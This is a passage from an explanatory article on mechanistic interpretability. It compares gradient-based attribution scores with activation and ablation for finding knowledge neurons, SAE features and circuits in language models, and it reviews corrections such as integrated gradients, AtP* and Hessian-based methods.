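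Setting the gradient-selected neurons to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, compared with 1.5% for the activation-selected neurons. Doubling the activation of the gradient-selected neurons raised the probability by 31%, while doubling that of the activation-selected neurons lowered it by 1.3%. The gradient scores therefore also predicted the sign of the effect correctly, at least for groups of neurons with high positive scores.

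The activation-selected neurons were barely specific to individual facts. Their average activation was 2.47 on prompts that expressed the fact and 2.24 on random prompts. For the gradient-selected neurons, the averages were 0.49 and −0.02 (activations in BERT can be slightly negative). Two facts about different relations, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared an average of 1.9 activation-selected neurons but only 0.1 gradient-selected ones.

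A 29% fall is relative, so an answer with a probability of 60% would drop to about 43% and might still be the model's first choice. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) made this a central criticism in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* They applied the same method to grammar and found one neuron in BERT associated with "this" and "that", and another with "these" and "those". Suppressing the plural neuron lowered the probability of plural words and raised that of most singular ones. But across four sets of test sentences, suppressing such neurons reversed the model's choice between the right and wrong word in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which editing the selected neurons produced the intended new answer 1.66% to 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

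Niu and colleagues also question what the neurons represent. Suppressing the plural neuron made "scattered" less likely, even though "scattered rioting" is grammatical. The word occurs more often with plural nouns, so the neuron seems to track which words tend to appear together rather than a rule of grammar. They conclude that such neurons do not store knowledge and that the rest of the model determines the final output.

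This is a strong objection to the name "knowledge neurons", but not to the comparison with activation, since gradients did find neurons with larger effects than activation did. Those effects were often still too small to change the answer. A ranking can't show this, because some neuron always ranks first, however small its effect.

### Masking features in Gemma

Shu and colleagues ran a similar comparison on SAE features in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. They used SQuAD, a dataset in which each question comes with a passage of about 120 words, and the answer is a short phrase from the passage. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly, ranked the features for each question by average score or average activation over the tokens, and set the top features to zero at every token. This is the share of answers that still matched a reference answer exactly:

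| Features masked | Chosen by gradient score | Chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.5% | 94.8% |
| 10 | 51.2% | 91.8% |
| 20 | 39.5% | 85.5% |
| 30 | 37.8% | 75.4% |
| About 51 | 30.6% | 53.4% |

Masking the single feature with the highest gradient score did more damage than masking the 20 most active features. Only 18% of the features on the longest activation list were also on the longest gradient list.

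The gradient lists also depended more on the question than the activation lists did. For two questions about the same passage, the longest activation lists shared 90% of their features, while the longest gradient lists shared 50%. The activation ranking mostly reflects the passage. Templeton and colleagues also saw the gradient ranking change when they changed the question about Kobe Bryant, but the overlap figures here are averages over a whole dataset.

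The results above come from layer 9. With the longest feature lists, the gap between the two methods was larger at layers 20 and 31. At layer 20, gradient selection left 9.1% exact matches and activation selection left 73.8%. At layer 31, the figures were 6.5% and 69.5%. In Llama 3 8B, masking ten features left 58.1% exact matches with gradient selection and 80.0% with activation selection. Gradient selection therefore has an advantage in more than one layer and model, although the size of the advantage varies.

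Shu and colleagues also replaced the top ten features for one question with the top ten for another question about the same passage. The model then gave the second question's answer 8.0% of the time when features were selected by gradient score and 4.6% when they were selected by activation. The inserted features were rarely enough to produce an answer by themselves. Replacing more features worked less well, probably because so many changes made the output incoherent.

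Incoherence is a concern for the masking results too, because the study did not mask random features of similar activity as a control. At layer 20, 9.1% of answers matched exactly, but a score that gives credit for shared words was 38%, so many failed answers were partly right. The later layers ran on the SAE's reconstruction, but reconstruction error can hardly have caused the wrong answers, because masking only the lowest-ranked feature left every answer correct.

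With both methods, masking up to about 51 of the lowest-ranked features left about 98% of answers unchanged, even though the two lists of lowest-ranked features had almost nothing in common. Most active features have little effect on the answer, so harmless ones are easy to find, and only the top of the ranking distinguishes a good method from a bad one. The lists contained only features with positive scores, so the experiment did not test whether gradients can identify features that make the answer less likely.

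### Checking features one at a time

Group tests like these do not show whether an individual score is accurate. Marks and colleagues checked this in Pythia-70M on 30 inputs such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete", not "managers". For each feature and each SAE error at each token, they plotted the estimated effect against the exact one.

They describe the estimates as generally quite good but sometimes too small. The clearest exceptions were the first layer's MLP and the residual stream in early layers. Integrated gradients with ten points made the estimates significantly more accurate.

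Ablating only a few of the highest-scoring features together eliminated the model's ability to choose the right verb, even with the SAE errors left in place. Achieving the same effect with neurons required ablating hundreds of them.

Pythia-70M has only six layers, and subject-verb agreement is a simple task. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, repeated the check on Gemma 1 2B, which has about 30 times as many parameters. Their prompts gave a few examples of a task, such as "hot → cold, big → small", and the model had to infer the task and continue. The correlation between estimated and actual effects was fairly low before layer 6, whereas in Pythia it had been low only in the first two layers or so. For SAEs outside the residual stream, the estimates became adequate only in the last third of the model. The team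 therefore concentrated on layers 10 to 15.

Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that the quality of their SAEs, the harder task or their way of combining tokens could also explain the poorer predictions, so their result doesn't show that gradient scores get worse as models grow. They ablated each feature at all tokens of one type, such as all the arrows, at once. If several arrows carry the same information, the individual scores won't add up to the joint effect, even if each is accurate for its own token. The Claude 3 Sonnet result came from a middle layer, where the estimates tend to be better. Good agreement there doesn't guarantee good agreement at other layers, so it is sensible to ablate a sample of features in whichever layer one is studying.

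### A benchmark for circuits

The largest comparison of scoring methods, *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), covers attention heads, MLPs and the connections between them, but not SAE features. *MIB* tested the methods on four models, with tasks that included the sentences about John and Mary, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions.

Each method scores all the connections in a model. The benchmark keeps the highest-scoring ones as a circuit and gives all other connections their values from a second prompt, one that usually has a different answer. It then calculates

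f = (M_circuit − M_empty) / (M_model − M_empty),

where M is the average logit difference, and "empty" means that every connection has its value from the second prompt. If M is 3 for the whole model, −3 for the empty circuit and 2.4 for the circuit, f is 5.4/6 = 0.9. The benchmark repeats this for circuits of many sizes and averages the distance between f and 1. A perfect method would get 0, and random scores get about 0.7.

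The table gives this distance for three of the tests. Exact patching measures each connection's effect by intervening on it, while the two gradient methods estimate that effect.

| Scoring method | GPT-2 Small, names | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, names | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
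| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In Qwen, the gradient estimates produced much better circuits than exact patching, which they are meant to approximate. The same happened in a small model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen connection from the circuit above a randomly chosen one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. Attribution patching scored 0.73, the version with integrated gradients scored 0.81, and exact patching scored only 0.28.

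Exact patching may have done worse partly because it is so slow that the team ran it on fewer examples. A more basic limitation is that it tests each connection with all the others intact, whereas building a circuit means replacing thousands of them at once. Gradient methods also score connections separately, so this doesn't explain why they did better, but it does mean the benchmark measures something other than the accuracy of individual scores. Mueller and colleagues, citing Syed and colleagues, say that plain attribution patching approximates individual effects poorly. It can still rank enough of the right connections near the top to reproduce the model's behaviour.

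The choice of reference value also made a large difference. In GPT-2, attribution patching scored 0.03 when the reference values came from the second prompt and 0.29 when they were averages. The benchmark tests the circuits with a second prompt, which favours scores calculated the same way.

Another part of the benchmark tests whether SAE features are good units, not whether gradients rank them well. Researchers hypothesize that the model uses some variable, such as the position of the correct option in a list, and use training to select features that carry it. They then copy those features from one prompt to another and check whether the answer changes as predicted. In Gemma 2 2B, on easy science questions, this worked for the position variable 54% of the time with SAE features and 63% with the ordinary entries of the internal vector, averaged over layers. Even a perfect ranking of SAE features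 may therefore rank units that only roughly match the model's own variables.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which three teams tried to improve on the benchmark's circuit results. One team averaged the scores from three gradient methods and a learned pruning method. On Qwen's multiple-choice questions, this reduced the distance from 0.05 for the best single method to 0.04, so there was little left to gain by this measure. The improvement was clearer on a second measure, which rewards finding components that help the model with the task. For GPT-2 on the sentences about names, the score rose from 1.85 to 2.43, compared with 2.30 for exact patching.

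Another team noticed that some connections had positive scores on one sample of a task's prompts and negative scores on another. Their method recalculates the scores on many random resamples and discards connections whose sign is unstable. Combined with other changes to how the circuit is chosen, this matched or slightly improved on the best earlier results in several tests. It did worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, where the distance was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain attribution patching. Scores with an unstable sign can still be correct, because a connection can help on some prompts and hurt on others. A sign averaged over a task may therefore not hold for a particular prompt.

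### When the scores come from a separate classifier

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) reports a much more negative result for SAE features. They used GPT-2 Small, an SAE with 32,768 features at layer 7, and single sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. They trained a classifier to predict the label from the feature activations at the last token, and it was correct about three quarters of the time.

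They then scored each feature's contribution to the classifier's output in three ways. The first was integrated gradients. The second was the gradient multiplied by the difference between the feature's activation and its average activation on 100 training sentences. The third was SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs according to how much each one adds when combined with different sets of the others.

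Xie and Al-Moubayed measured the features' actual effects by steering GPT-2. They raised 116 features one at a time at the last token, each in proportion to its usual activation, and recorded how much the logit of "wonderful" rose relative to that of "awful". When the classifier was a small neural network, the rankings from the three methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. The rankings correlated with the size of the steering effects at only 0.20 to 0.28, and with the signed effects at −0.16 to −0.03. With a linear classifier, for which the three methods are mathematically identical, the correlation was 0.26 with the size of the effects and −0.05 with the signed effects.

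These scores are not estimates of the effects that the study measured. In attribution as Templeton and colleagues and Marks and colleagues calculate it, the gradient runs from the model's own output back through its later layers. Here it runs only through the classifier:

score = (activation − average activation) × (slope of the classifier's output)

This formula leaves out GPT-2's later layers, but the steering effect depends entirely on them. A classifier can read information from a model's activations that the model itself does not use. Suppose a feature fires on reviews of low-budget horror films, and most such reviews are negative. The classifier could rely heavily on the feature even if GPT-2 does not use it when choosing between "wonderful" and "awful".

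Xie and Al-Moubayed deliberately separated the classifier from the language model to judge the explanations by their fit to the language model. Their result shows that a classifier trained on a model's features can be a poor guide to what drives the model, and that three attribution methods can agree simply because they all describe the same classifier. But the study did not test gradients taken through the language model itself, so it is weak evidence against them.

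A second choice probably accounts for much of the failure to predict direction. To get one score per feature, the study averaged the signed scores over 2,000 sentences. For the linear classifier, this average equals

(classifier weight) × (average activation on the 2,000 sentences − average activation on the 100 training sentences).

Both sets are random samples of the same film reviews, so the difference in brackets should be close to zero, and its sign depends mostly on chance. Suppose a feature's weight is 2 and its average activation is 0.50 on the large sample and 0.55 on the small one. Its score is −0.1, although increasing its activation would push the classifier towards "positive". With a different 100 training sentences, the small sample's average might have been 0.45 and the score +0.1. The classifier's raw weights avoid this problem, and their correlation with the signed steering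 effects was 0.41.

Scores for individual sentences also avoid the averaging. In a test on 100 sentences that ablated only active features, these scores had a correlation with the signed effects of 0.14 for the linear classifier and 0.09 for the neural network, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged scores. The positive correlations are an improvement but still very weak, as one might expect when the gradient bypasses the model.

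Xie and Al-Moubayed also ran a test with known causes. They deleted the only sentiment word from each of 100 sentences, and added a clause made of "it was" and a sentiment word to each of 100 neutral sentences. GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions and 70% of the insertions. The scores identified the features whose activation had changed with an AUROC of 0.79 for insertions but 0.52 for deletions, which is hardly better than guessing.

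Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to detect. Two other explanations seem at least as plausible. First, the added clause puts the sentiment word right at the end of the text, where the study reads the features, while a deleted word could have been anywhere in the sentence. Second, a feature that disappears with the deleted word is no longer active in the edited sentence, which leaves little for a score to detect.

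The success with insertions also calls for caution, because the averaged scores, which are the same for every sentence, reached 0.79 too. The result therefore does not show that the attribution was correct for the particular sentence. A change in a feature's activation is also different from an effect on the output. When the researchers ablated features in the edited sentences, the correlation between the sentence's own scores and the measured effects was 0.54 for insertions and 0.25 for deletions.

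### How far to trust a score

The evidence is strongest for the top of the ranking. In BERT, Gemma 2 and Llama 3, the units with the highest gradient scores mattered far more than the most active ones, and in the benchmark's circuits, high-scoring connections can jointly reproduce much of a model's behaviour. A feature near the top is therefore a good candidate for ablation. The order is less certain further down, partly because many effects there are so small that a modest error can swap two features.

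The one-at-a-time checks support treating a score as a measure of the size of a feature's effect in the middle and later layers of the models tested, but in early layers a feature with a small score can have a large effect. A threshold such as "at least 0.5" is meaningful only if researchers have compared some scores with ablations in the same layer. They should also report the change in the logit difference itself, since even the top-ranked feature may have too little effect to change the answer.

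Researchers have tested the sign of gradient scores least directly. Doubling and suppressing knowledge neurons moved the answer's probability in the predicted directions, and the check in Pythia covered positive and negative effects. But Dai and colleagues and Shu and colleagues selected only units with high positive scores. Features that oppose an answer need separate tests of whether removing them strengthens the model's preference for it. These tests should use each prompt's own scores, because averaging across prompts can reverse a score's sign or cancel the score out.

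## When do gradient scores go wrong, and can they be corrected?

A gradient score predicts the effect of a possibly large change in a feature's activation from the slope at its actual value. The prediction fails if the slope varies greatly over the range of that change. This can produce false negatives, where a driving feature's score is far too small and it ranks low, and false positives, where a prompt-associated feature's score is so inflated that it looks like a driving one. Researchers have proposed several corrections, but some no longer estimate the effect of removing one feature by itself.

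### Flat slopes

Suppose M rises with a feature's activation until the activation reaches 1 and then stays level, so M(z) = min(z, 1). At z = 3 the slope is 0, so the feature's attribution is also 0. But removing the feature lowers M from 1 to 0. This failure, called saturation, produces false negatives.

The opposite shape, flat at first and then rising, produces false positives. If M(z) = max(z − 2, 0), the slope at z = 3 is 1, so the attribution is 3, but removing the feature lowers M by only 1.

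Integrated gradients handles both cases by averaging the slope over the whole path from the reference value z′ to the actual activation z:

attribution = (z − z′) × ∫₀¹ M′(z′ + t(z − z′)) dt

Here M′ is the slope of M, and t runs from 0 at the reference value to 1 at the actual activation. In the first example, the slope is 1 for the first third of the path from 0 to 3 and 0 for the rest. The average slope is therefore 1/3, and multiplying it by the change in activation, 3, gives the true effect of 1.

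Software replaces the integral with an average over a few points, so the result depends on the number and position of those points. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) spaces the points evenly and includes the actual value but not the reference value. In the same example, this gives 0.6 with five points and 0.9 with ten. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (2026) includes the reference value instead of the actual value, which gives 1.2 with ten points. The two versions converge as the number of points grows.

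Integrated gradients needs a forward and a backward pass at each point along its path. Applying it to one feature at a time therefore takes more compute than ablating the feature, which needs one forward pass and gives the exact effect. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) estimates that using ten points for each head separately would take about 25 days of GPU time per task. Integrated gradients takes less compute than ablation only if many components share the same path.

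Hanna and colleagues do this with EAP-IG, which scores the connections between components. They blend the input embeddings of two prompts, such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet", in several proportions and run each blend through the whole model. Five blends were enough in GPT-2 Small, so the method takes roughly five times the compute of plain attribution. On six tasks, EAP-IG's circuits reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as those from plain attribution, although circuits from exact patching sometimes did better than both.

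Marks and colleagues instead blend the activations of one layer at a time, which takes more compute in deeper models. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, blending the inputs did as well as or better than blending the activations in 10 of 11 tests, on the measure that rewards finding helpful components.

Sharing a path has the drawback of changing what the scores measure. Suppose M = xy, where x and y are the activations of two features and both equal 1. Removing either feature lowers M from 1 to 0, and the ordinary gradient correctly gives each an attribution of 1. If both activations shrink together along the path, the average slope for each is ½. The two scores then add up to the effect of removing both features, but each is half the effect of removing that feature alone.

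*Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that blending inputs also requires a matched second prompt, which makes the method hard to use on ordinary text. Blending a layer's activations towards zero avoids this problem.

A poor choice of output measure can make the slope zero for every feature. Some researchers use the KL divergence to measure how far an intervention moves the model's probabilities from their original values. On the original run this distance is zero, its minimum, so its slope is also zero and plain attribution finds nothing. A logit difference does not have this problem, and Hanna and colleagues can still use the KL divergence because its slope is nonzero on their blended prompts.

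### Saturated attention

Attention weights saturate easily. If a token competes with one other token and its attention score is 5 higher, it receives 99.3% of the attention. Lowering its score until the two are equal would reduce its share to 50%, but the slope at the starting point predicts a fall of only 3 percentage points.

Kramár and colleagues correct this in AtP\*, their improved version of attribution patching. An attention head computes its attention weights from vectors called queries and keys. The correction substitutes a query or key from the second prompt, recomputes the attention weights exactly, and uses the gradient only to estimate how the change in those weights affects the output. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two forward passes.

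One test of the correction used Pythia 12B and two prompts that ask for a city's country, the first giving Barcelona and the second Beijing. Many of the components that plain attribution wrongly ranked low were queries and keys that substantially changed where a head attended. Recomputing attention accounted for most of the improvement in this test.

The correction covers only the first step after a query or key. An SAE feature in the residual stream can affect the queries and keys of many heads in many layers, so applying the same idea to SAE features would mean recomputing attention separately for each one.

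### Effects that nearly cancel

A component's direct effect on the logits often has the opposite sign to its indirect effect through later components. When the two nearly cancel, a small error in either can cause the component to be missed.

Suppose a neuron's direct effect is 2 and its indirect effect is −1.8, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, it estimates that effect as −1.98, and the score is 0.02, a tenth of the true total. The same error can create a false positive. If the true effects were 2 and −2, the score would be −0.2 instead of 0.

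AtP\* addresses the false negatives with a step called GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream, and averages the absolute values of the scores. Suppose the neuron is in a 24-layer model and its whole indirect effect passes through one later layer. Blocking that layer gives a score of 2, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 22 gives 0.02. GradDrop divides the total by 23 instead of 24, because blocking the neuron's own layer always gives 0. The result is about 0.11, more than five times the original score.

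The neuron may now rank high enough for a researcher to test it, but the new score has no sign and no longer estimates the total effect.

Kramár and colleagues checked whether cancellation explained the results for the neurons that GradDrop helped most. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as expected if direct and indirect effects partly cancelled. Another had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between different indirect effects.

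GradDrop adds one backward pass per layer, or about half that if it reuses some intermediate results. It helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP\* for a single pair of prompts and plain attribution patching for neurons averaged over many prompts.

### Curvature in later layers

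Zhang and Wang take a more general approach, which is to keep the next term of the approximation. Let δ be the change to an internal vector h. Then

M(h + δ) − M(h) = δ · g + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

The gradient g gives the slope, as before. The Hessian H is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how g changes as h changes, and δᵀHδ measures the curvature of M along δ. When we remove an SAE feature, δ is −zd, so a feature that supports the answer gets a negative score.

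If M(z) = z² and removal changes z from 2 to 0, then δ = −2. The slope at z = 2 is 4, so the first-order estimate is 4 × (−2) = −8, but the true change is 0 − 4 = −4. The second derivative is 2, so the correction is ½ × (−2)² × 2 = 4, and the corrected estimate is −8 + 4 = −4. It is exact here because z² has no terms above second order.

Zhang and Wang also define a reliability score, which compares the correction with the estimate:

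|δᵀHδ| / (2|δ · g|)

In the example, the score is 8/16 = 0.5. A score near zero suggests that the estimate is sound, while a score near 1 means that curvature could drastically change the estimate's size or even reverse its sign. If the correction and the estimate have opposite signs, as here, the estimate is probably too large and may be a false positive. If they have the same sign, the estimate is probably too small and may be a false negative.

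For a vector of 4,096 numbers, the Hessian has almost 17 million entries, but the calculation doesn't need them individually. One backward pass gives g. A second backward pass, applied to the number g · δ, gives the vector Hδ, called a Hessian-vector product. Its dot product with δ gives the curvature term. The whole calculation took slightly less than three times as long as plain attribution.

Zhang and Wang found that gradient scores can't be corrected by the simpler method of using only the component's own curvature, such as the known curve of a neuron's activation function. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the correlation between the two was 0.04. Correcting with the local value gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. They conclude that most of the error comes from how later layers respond to the change.

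They then tested the correction on attention heads. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. "Names" refers to the sentences about John and Mary, and "facts" refers to factual prompts, each compared with a version that has one token replaced at random. The five-step version divides δ into five equal parts and recalculates the slope and curvature at the start of each.

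| Model and task | Plain attribution | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |

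In Llama, the method reduced the error by 82% at best, on names. It reduced the error by only 8% on facts, which are closer to the question about Kobe Bryant. It is unclear why so much error remains. Integrated gradients along one head's own path should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, but in Gemma it left almost the same error as the five-step correction. This suggests that the remaining errors share a cause that neither method removes.

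In Pythia 410M, the one-step correction more than doubled the error, because the change was too large for the slope and curvature at one point to describe it. The problem is milder in the attention example, where the true fall was 49 percentage points and the slope alone predicted 3. Adding the curvature term raises the prediction to 12, and taking five smaller steps raises it to 48.9. In the first example, min(z, 1), the one-step correction changes nothing, because the second derivative at z = 3 is also zero.

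Correcting a feature's score with a Hessian-vector product also takes more compute than ablating the feature, which gives the exact effect. Unlike the gradient, a Hessian-vector product is specific to one δ, so isolating each feature's effect requires a separate product. Zhang and Wang describe a faster method that gets the corrections for all components from one shared product, but these corrections include interactions between components. With M = xy, for example, the first-order estimates for removing x or y alone are already exact, and a shared product would halve both, just as a shared path does in integrated gradients.

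The reliability score contains the same curvature term as the one-step correction, so anyone who has calculated the score can make that correction without extra computation. The score is therefore more useful for choosing which components need several steps or a real ablation. In Pythia 410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the heads and neurons tested. These included 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

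Plain attribution produced a false negative for one attention head in GPT-2 Small. The head detects repeated names and has the seventh-largest true effect on the names task, at 0.765. Plain attribution estimated this effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold, and the one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. Without the correction, a researcher who tested only the top 20 heads would have missed it.

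Zhang and Wang leave one source of curvature, the SAE's encoder, to later work. Ablating a feature changes h along the feature's decoder direction without rerunning that SAE's encoder, so the encoder's curvature matters mainly when the gradient passes back through SAEs in later layers.

The correction reduced the average error for SAE features by 81.5% at one layer of GPT-2 Small and 85.5% at another, in a test of about 2,500 features per layer. But the uncorrected scores already correlated with the measured effects at 0.9996 or higher, so there was almost nothing to correct. Changing one feature is usually a much smaller change than replacing a head's whole output, so uncorrected scores should tend to be more accurate for single features than for heads or layers. However, the correlation was only about 0.81 in Claude 3 Sonnet and fairly low in the early layers of Gemma 1 2B, so GPT-2 may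 be an unusually easy case.

### Changing the backward pass

Two other methods change the rules that the backward pass follows in each layer, and they use about as much compute as attribution patching.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for dividing a network's output among its parts. During the backward pass, its rules treat some quantities as constants, including attention weights and the factor by which normalisation rescales a vector. They also replace the slope of an activation function f at x with the ratio f(x)/x.

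This ratio is the average slope between 0 and x for any function that passes through zero. For min(z, 1) at z = 3, it is 1/3, so the attribution is 3 × 1/3 = 1, the same as integrated gradients but without the extra points. The ratio is less suitable when the reference value isn't zero. Lowering z from 3 to 2 doesn't change min(z, 1), and the ordinary gradient is correctly 0, but the ratio is still 1/3.

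The correlation between estimated and measured effects for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large rose from 0.006 to 0.956 on 100 pairs of sentences with the two names swapped. It rose less for attention outputs. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also tested SAE features in Pythia-70M, and the resulting circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as circuits from ten-step integrated gradients.

However, researchers have to choose suitable rules for each model architecture. Treating attention weights as constants also removes any effect a feature has by changing where a head attends, so a feature that works only this way would be a false negative.

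*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) changes the backward pass for a different purpose. Its method, GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), is meant to estimate what happens when several interacting components change together. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two tokens that carry the same information. Lowering the attention score of one token shifts attention to the other, so the output doesn't change and the gradient is zero. The gradient is correct for this single change, but it misses the effect of lowering both scores. Ablating one component at a time also misses this kind of redundancy.

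To find such cases, GIM recalculates the attention weights during the backward pass as if attention were spread more evenly, which stops the gradients from cancelling. It also treats the normalisation factor as a constant, and it halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities.

The halving prevents double counting. In one example from Edin and colleagues, a number X = 3 enters both sides of a product, as 4X and 5X, so the product is 12 × 15 = 180. Setting X to zero lowers the product by 180, but the ordinary gradient predicts a drop of 360. The z² example has the same error, because z² is z times itself. Halving is wrong when a component feeds only one side of the product, as in M = xy, and Edin and colleagues acknowledge that it is too coarse for such cases.

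How well GIM works depends on the test. In the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, it averaged 2.13 on the measure that rewards finding helpful components, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG with blended inputs and 0.93 for plain attribution patching. When Zhang and Wang measured the effects of individual heads, GIM had larger errors than plain attribution in 12 of 13 tests. But in a smaller comparison on Pythia 410M, it reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. GIM is a reasonable choice for finding groups of components that work together, but risky for estimating what one feature does alone.

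### Where to use real ablations

Researchers verify gradient scores by ablating the highest-scoring features, which exposes false positives but misses false negatives. They therefore also need to ablate some low-scoring features.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, show that such a sample can also improve the other estimates. They divide a layer's neurons into eight groups by the size of their scores, measure a few from each group exactly, and add the median error to every estimate they haven't checked. They use the remaining measurements on the neurons with the largest scores. In Gemma 2 9B, they measured 256 of the 14,336 neurons in a layer. The average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they spent the same amount of time checking only the largest scores.

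The sample has to cover the whole range of scores. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from only the highest-scoring neurons, the correction made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings. Even a good correction of this kind mainly improves the sizes of the estimates, because adding the same number to all of them doesn't change their order from most positive to most negative.

Errors can also recur across prompts. On factual prompts, corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in estimates of attention heads' average effects by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models. On the names task, the same approach increased the error by 52% in one of those models. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested either version on SAE features.

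A careful user could work in this order:

1. Choose an output measure whose slope isn't zero on the original run, such as a logit difference, and calculate the plain gradient score of every active feature.
2. Ablate a sample of features from the whole range of scores, including some close to zero, and compare the results with the estimates.
3. If the errors are large, try integrated gradients or another correction and check it against the same sample, because a correction can make the estimates worse.
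4. Ablate the features with the largest absolute scores one at a time, and use the measured effects instead of the estimates.
5. Test the remaining features in random groups to find out whether any large effects are still missing.

Kramár and colleagues developed the last step, which sets an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the effect of any component they may have missed. They patch many random groups of the remaining components, then calculate the limit from the difference between the average effect of groups that contain a given component and that of groups that don't. The calculation assumes that effects within a group roughly add up, so it is less reliable when features interact strongly.

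On a short prompt, it may be simpler to ablate every active feature, as Templeton and colleagues did. Kramár and colleagues note that this stays practical in larger models than ablating neurons does, because so few features are active at once.

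## How does a feature's effect reach the answer through other features?

An attribution score estimates how much a feature contributes to an answer, but not by which route. A feature for Los Angeles might promote "Sacramento" directly, or it might activate a later feature for California that promotes "Sacramento". Both routes can produce the same score. To tell the routes apart, researchers estimate how features affect one another and combine these estimates into a graph that leads from the prompt to the answer.

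### Direct and indirect effects

A feature's indirect effect on the answer is the part of its total effect that passes through other features. The rest, which reaches the output without changing any other feature, is its direct effect.

In an invented example, a Los Angeles feature in an early layer has an activation of 2. Each unit of that activation raises the output measure M by 0.1 directly and raises the activation of a later California feature by 0.6. Each unit of the California feature's activation raises M by 1.5. The Los Angeles feature's direct effect on M is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, its indirect effect through the California feature is 2 × 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.8, and its total effect is 2.0.

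Ordinary attribution gives the Los Angeles feature a score of 2.0, because the backward pass follows both routes at once. To separate them, we can run the backward pass from the California feature's activation, using that as the output measure. The Los Angeles feature then gets a score of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, which estimates how much of the California feature's activation it accounts for. In a graph whose nodes are features, this score is the weight of the edge from the Los Angeles feature to the California feature.

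Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which features the graph includes. Templeton and colleagues used an SAE at only one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, so the slope included everything that happened in later layers without showing it separately. A graph needs features at many layers to show those intermediate steps.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. They build a graph, which they call a sparse feature circuit, in four steps:

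1. Run the model with all the SAEs spliced in. Each feature at each token becomes a node, and so does each SAE error.
2. Estimate every node's total effect on M by attribution, and keep the nodes whose absolute score exceeds a threshold.
3. For each pair of connected nodes, estimate how much of the earlier node's effect on M passes through the later one.
4. Keep the edges whose absolute score exceeds a second threshold.

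The edge score in the third step is a product of three numbers:

(change in the earlier node) × (slope of the later node) × (slope of M)

The first slope is with respect to the earlier node, and the second is with respect to the later one. In the invented example, the edge from Los Angeles to California has a score of 2 × 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.8, which equals the indirect effect.

A feature in one layer's residual stream can affect a feature in the next layer's residual stream directly or through attention or MLP features in between, which have edges of their own. To leave only the direct effect on the edge between them, Marks and colleagues subtract the product of the slopes along each intermediate route from the total slope. If the total slope is 0.8 and 0.5 of that comes through an MLP feature, the direct edge should use only the remaining 0.3.

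They applied the method to verb agreement, in sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like". To test a circuit, they set every node outside it to its average value and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. Fewer than 100 nodes preserved most of the preference, while a neuron circuit needed about 1,500 to preserve half. The comparison somewhat favors the features, because some of the nodes are SAE errors, each of which is a whole vector. They also left the earliest layers intact, because features there respond to particular words and the test sentences used different ones. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) disputes that neuron circuits have to be large.

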